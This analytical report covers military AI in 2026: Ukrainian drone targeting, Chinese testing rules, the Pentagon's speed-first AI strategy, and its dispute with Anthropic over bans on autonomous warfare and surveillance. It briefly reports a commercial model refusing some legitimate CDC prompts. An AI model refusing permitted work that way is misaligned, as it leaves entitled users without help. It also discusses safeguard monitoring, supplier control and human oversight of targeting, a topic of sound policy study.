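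Ukraine has its own reasons to care about such errors. The civilians near the front are mostly Ukrainian, and both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, so software that confuses similar vehicles could attack Ukrainian tanks. The danger is probably small for now because most civilians have left the areas where these drones fly, and a human has usually chosen the target seconds earlier. It would grow if developers let drones search for targets themselves over longer distances, and today's hit rates would be a poor basis for predicting how those drones would behave.

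Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider whether wars like the one in Ukraine make armies deploy AI that they cannot fully control. They argue that shortages and lack of time may favor whatever is ready first, and that an army short of people may give more of its work to AI. They call the first effect "plausible but highly conditional," because it depends on how much safety reduces performance and how strongly armies prefer predictable weapons. Ukraine's experience with drones supports both parts of that judgment, since the war has cut paperwork and waiting, but pilots still reject weapons they cannot rely on.

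The United States and Ukraine judged one American weapon differently. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. That same year, the Pentagon chose a version of the Altius for Replicator. The versions may have differed, and few American test ranges can reproduce Russian jamming. Still, Ukraine was under more pressure and judged the weapon's performance more strictly. A simple race to the bottom would not predict that, although the case doesn't show which military was more careful with bystanders.

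### China's rules and military journals

In a December 2021 position paper, China's government urged states to keep weapons that use AI under human control. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But in a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. This definition excludes any weapon with an off switch, which the American directive could still count as autonomous.

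China also has formal testing rules. According to state media, regulations that took effect in February 2022 set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service, similar to American developmental and operational testing. The rules show that Chinese officials see the need to test weapons in realistic conditions, but they don't indicate how often programs skip a step or what happens when a weapon fails.

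Chinese military writing is often more candid than official statements. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried that China's forces lacked good military data, that AI systems might be unreliable or easy to deceive, and that testing methods were inadequate. American experts raise some very similar concerns about the Pentagon. However, writers may exaggerate problems to win research money, and an academic's journal article does not show what a program office does.

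The Communist Party's insistence on control could make China either less or more willing to use autonomous weapons. Leaders who want every important decision to come from the top may refuse to let a machine choose targets, but those who distrust their junior officers may prefer a machine that follows its program. Both arguments are reasonable, and no public record of Chinese weapons decisions shows which has more influence.

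Corruption is another reason for doubt. In July 2023 the Chinese military's equipment department asked the public to report corruption in purchasing since October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period and later became defense minister, was expelled from the party in 2024 over bribery. An official who takes bribes from a supplier may also approve a bad test result. But no public evidence links the scandal to an AI weapon.

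China has no public counterpart to GAO or DOT&E, and its press cannot freely investigate the armed forces. The lack of reported accidents with Chinese autonomous weapons is therefore almost no evidence that they are safe. China may be learning from other countries' wars. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. Data from Russian drones could help Chinese engineers find faults without China going to war, though mostly faults that appear in combat.

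This secrecy can affect American behavior too. Some senior US military leaders have said that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to an older Congressional Research Service briefing. If they decide that China is developing such weapons, they will be relying on intelligence, parades and state television, none of which is likely to show how often Chinese drones fail tests.

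## Commercial AI models inside the Pentagon, 2025–2026

When the Pentagon buys a commercial AI model, it gets a product that a company trained and tested while competing with rivals. If the company missed a fault because its testers had days instead of months, the fault can reach officers planning an air campaign. The military can add its own tests and restrictions, or it can insist that the supplier drop some of theirs. Its biggest dispute with an AI company in 2026 was over two restrictions that the company refused to drop.

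### What the Pentagon bought

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used special versions called Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon also hired Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions, according to C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site.

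Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for military customers, keeps some of this protection, but its monitoring cannot block anything. It only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

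The government has a practical reason to want fewer filters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A filter that stops amateurs from asking about dangerous pathogens can easily hinder people whose job is to study them. But fewer filters for the government also mean that a public chatbot's safeguards are a poor guide to those on its military version.

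Most military personnel use these models through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025. More than 1.3 million people had used it after five months, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. Users could also build agents, programs that use a model to do tasks with little supervision. *Agent Network*, an article by the contractors' networking group Potomac Officers Club, cites an unnamed Pentagon source who said personnel built over 100,000 semi-autonomous agents in five weeks. The agents did tasks such as analyzing images and drafting reports. These figures show how fast the technology spread, but they are weak evidence of how much danger the department accepted, because a mistake in a draft is usually easy to correct.

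### The January 2026 strategy

In a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion." A supplier that needed three months to adapt a model for military use would therefore be at a disadvantage, even if it spent the time on tests.

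He also created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive the laws that require operational and live-fire testing, but those laws were written for major weapons programs. Most of the rules that would slow down a chatbot or a planning tool are the department's own, so the board could waive them.

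The memo lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers." This could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of data, or treating the tests themselves as obstacles. Hegseth told officials to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war," which suggests he would accept less testing if testing conflicted with other aims.

He credited America's lead in commercial AI to competition among small teams with transparent measures of results, and wanted the department to work the same way. The AI office was to rank projects by speed and impact, and to measure how often people used each system and how much it helped their missions. Future funding would depend mainly on use and impact. Military exercises that did not make meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

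A defense secretary ordered the military to behave like the market, which is unusually direct evidence for the view that it may come to do so. The measures he named do not include errors, near misses or faults found before release. A team that spends an extra month looking for rare failures would fall in a ranking by speed, and might gain nothing for what it found. But a system that often fails its users should also do badly, since they will stop using it. The incentive to find faults is weakest for those that users don't notice, as it is for commercial products.

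The memo also makes a reasonable case for speed. Hegseth wanted operators to try new tools and report back within days rather than years, which is close to what Ding recommends after studying the Patriot. Models were improving quickly, and an old model may be less reliable than its replacement. His judgment that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" could be right for software that summarizes maintenance records, but the memo also covers software that helps choose targets, where that judgment is harder to defend.

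### The dispute over two limits

In the same memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department had already demanded this of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, while the two were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil.

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military, and by January 2026 they allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

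Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the first ban mainly on grounds of reliability. He told the department that Claude could not yet do the job dependably enough, given how grave a mistake might be, and that the company based this judgment on its knowledge of how its models fail. In a public statement on February 26, he called some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." He made a more political argument against mass surveillance, saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so restricting the department to "lawful" uses would not prevent them.

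The department's main argument was about who makes operational decisions, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also cited an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the one on January 3 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

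The concern about exceptions is serious because a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to respond. The worry about a sudden shutdown is weaker. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change a model once it is running on the department's systems, or turn it off. Amodei also told officials that Anthropic had no objection to the use its executive had asked about, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

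Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the company was essential, even though the first would label it a danger to national security.

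Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months for departments that depended on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal risk designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

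### Two courts and two laws

The designation rested on two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or maliciously add unwanted functions. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It relied instead on a loss of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's criticism in the press. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond before acting.

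On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic advocates for AI safety and that the Constitution protects this speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

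Katsas answered the point about the missing off switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new model, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is the government's best argument. Hegseth's 30-day rule strengthens it, because a department that keeps replacing its models continually depends on its suppliers' training decisions.

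Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Outside opinion is divided too. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

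The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems for now, including those that contractors run for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

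Anthropic kept a limit on Claude's use despite strong commercial pressure, telling the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Pentagon, which has a long tradition of testing weapons, insisted that Anthropic remove the limit. These roles reverse the usual picture of careless companies and cautious generals. But the Pentagon's demand doesn't prove that it meant to let Claude choose targets alone. It may have objected only to a supplier setting the rules, and its own directive on autonomous weapons still required reviews and tests.

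### Did rivals undercut Anthropic?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The timing suggests a race to the bottom, since OpenAI took the business while Anthropic was holding out for a safeguard. The terms are less clear evidence of one, because OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

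| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, and cleared staff |
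| Where the model runs | On systems run by the department or its partners | In the cloud only |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. Its ban applies only where policy requires human control, and Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the ban may not cover those weapons. OpenAI replies that the contract locks in the rules in force when it was signed. The clause on testing cites the 2023 directive by date, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date, so lawyers could argue about which version applies.

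Enforcement may be stronger under OpenAI's contract, however. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a banned use and no direct view of what the department did with Claude. OpenAI says that it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its lines, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon rather than in a data center. The second point is a good argument about a drone that loses its radio link, but it is less reassuring about planning software that stays connected and recommends targets to a headquarters. Both claims are also OpenAI's account of its own contract. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety measures that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater."

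OpenAI did some things that a company merely undercutting a rival would not do. It told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a risk, and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language ruling out domestic surveillance through purchased personal data. It also said the department had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

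In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several mainly supply chips or computing rather than models. The quoted phrase matches the department's standard demand, but individual contracts may contain further limits, as OpenAI's does.

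Competition among suppliers clearly gave the Pentagon leverage, since Hegseth told Anthropic that others would take its place. It is harder to show that any of those others gave up a limit they had previously held. Anthropic is the company known to have dropped limits during the negotiations, before refusing to drop the last two. Because the strictest supplier was gone, the department's suppliers as a group could become less restrictive even if no remaining company changed its rules. A study that tracked each company's policy over time would not detect this change.

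The Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions and used competition among the labs to get them, so race models in which companies cut safety to get ahead of one another do not quite fit this case either. An agreement among the labs to hold the same limits would have weakened the Pentagon's bargaining position, though it might run into the antitrust objections that chatbot subscribers raised in September.

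### New terms for every supplier

On June 5 President Trump extended this policy across the national security agencies in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

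These terms could also affect OpenAI, which says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards and can update the filters that check how people use its models. A filter that blocks a request prevents that use, at least in a small way. The government might approve the filters, and then nothing would change. But the government would make that decision, and Anthropic's experience would make a supplier hesitate to object.

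The memorandum also requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," and tells agencies to prioritize research on those qualities. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, which is close to what AI companies call alignment. The president thus asked for a quality that Hegseth, in his memo, had been willing to trade for speed. NSPM-11 also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it, and for standard testing methods within 120 days.

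Critics doubt that these protections will do much. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The stricter provisions are also all hard to measure. Officials can be held to rapid adoption month by month because it is easy to count, but a requirement to be "robust" means little until someone specifies a test.

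### What the department tested

According to a declaration by Anthropic, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers ran security tests and their own evaluations before each new version of Claude went into operational use. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic said it did not carry out or supervise this work. The company had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could catch any tampering, but the government did not rebut its account.

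This is more independent than most commercial testing, because the Pentagon can refuse to use a model. But the declaration, as Lin summarizes it, doesn't give the number of prompts, the length of testing or the passing score. The 18-month vetting that earned Anthropic its Top Secret clearance concerned security, and a company with good security can still sell a model that makes mistakes.

The 30-day rule leaves little time for these evaluations. Engineers cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. They have to train a new model and replace the old one completely, so earlier test results may no longer hold. If three suppliers each released a major model every quarter, testers would have to clear about one a month. Thirty days is more than some outside testers got before OpenAI released o3 in 2025, but the Pentagon has to fit everything into that time, including the security approvals and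 technical work that each deployment needs. The independent test office that might have checked the work had also lost most of its staff.

AI agents add to the testing workload. In April 2026 Robert Malpass, a deputy in the Pentagon's AI office, praised a team that had been working "on how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work processes that include AI. That suggests the methods were still in development when personnel had already built more than 100,000 agents. The department could not run an operational test on each one, so it would need to limit what agents can do or test the most dangerous kinds first.

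GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that none of the agencies, including the Pentagon, systematically collected lessons from them. A contracting team might therefore never hear of a useful testing clause that another team had discovered. The Pentagon agreed to fix this.

In court, the government stressed how little anyone can know about these models in advance. At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable." Those are good reasons to test a model thoroughly, and they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, which the department wants in use within a month of release.

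### Claude in the Iran campaign

The most serious known use of a commercial model came in the 2026 war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude in the campaign through Maven, Palantir's command software. The order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days, and the government required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. The department could therefore keep using a product in wartime that it had formally called a significant risk. Its continued use suggests that officials trusted the model's answers more than they trusted the company. The department may also have had no good alternative ready, which would support Trump's complaint in NSPM-11 about dependence on single suppliers.

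In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI during an active conflict.

The command's use of Claude is not enough to show whether Claude contributed to any civilian's death. A model that summarizes intercepted messages affects a strike differently from one that ranks targets. To determine the model's role in a mistaken strike, investigators would need the prompt, the model's answer, the other intelligence on the officer's screen, and a record of what the officer checked or changed. They would also have to ask whether the same error would have happened without AI, for example because an old map showed a barracks where there was now a clinic.

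The military would hold almost all of that evidence. Anthropic can't see the prompts, so it could not reconstruct what happened. Lawsuits are unlikely to uncover the records, given how the courts treated the families of the Iranian airliner's passengers. The secrecy also hampers Anthropic's safety work, because the company may never find out if its model misled a targeting officer.

### Who decides when the machine is fast?

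The department answers such worries by pointing to human decision-makers and the law. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, says that Agent Network, a system of AI agents for battle management, keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision." The agents scan for intelligence and offer options to commanders, who choose among them. NSPM-11 holds commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI. It also says that AI can spare civilians by making operations more precise, which is plausible where the alternative is an exhausted analyst with too many images to study.

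Human control is less useful if people have no time to exercise it. Potomac Officers Club reports that Agent Network will deliver options within seconds. A commander may take as long as the situation allows, but the system's purpose is to speed up the decision. The Patriot crews of 2003 also made the final decision to fire, and they trusted a wrong classification because they had been trained to. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Business of Military AI* adds that reducing people to "blips and data points on a screen" could make soldiers less sensitive to killing. That effect would be hard to measure, and it could also apply to older kinds of remote warfare.

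The law of war also sets no limit on how often a language model may misread a report, so a use can be lawful and still unreliable. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare addressed this problem crudely, by forbidding the use altogether. The department could address it better by requiring a measured error rate for each task, which "any lawful use" does not require by itself.

### Orders for speed and actual speed

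Hegseth's orders may change behavior less than they appear to. He required each of seven "pace-setting" projects to hold a first demonstration with its intended users by July 9, 2026. One project, Swarm Forge, started early. In January, troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, toward a column of inflatable tanks. The Pentagon announced Agent Network in June and named three regional commands as its first users, but announcing a project is easier than demonstrating that it works. Potomac Officers Club describes four of the other projects only by their goals. This lack of detail is weak evidence of delay because some of the work may be classified.

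Adoption has been quick but incomplete. The 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil are about 43 percent of the three million people it is meant to serve. Fortune reported in June that the Pentagon claimed a 1,775 percent increase in AI use while adoption remained below half. Funding may also be a constraint, as Lackey (2026) argued in July in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

If the bureaucracy slows the strategy down, testers may gain some of the time that the memo would have denied them, but they would not necessarily use it well. A model can wait months for a security approval or a budget transfer without being tested, then be rushed into service when the money arrives. Safety depends more on the standard testing methods that NSPM-11 called for, which were due on October 3. NSPM-11 provides for publishing them only "where appropriate," so outsiders may not learn whether testers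 were given a standard to apply.
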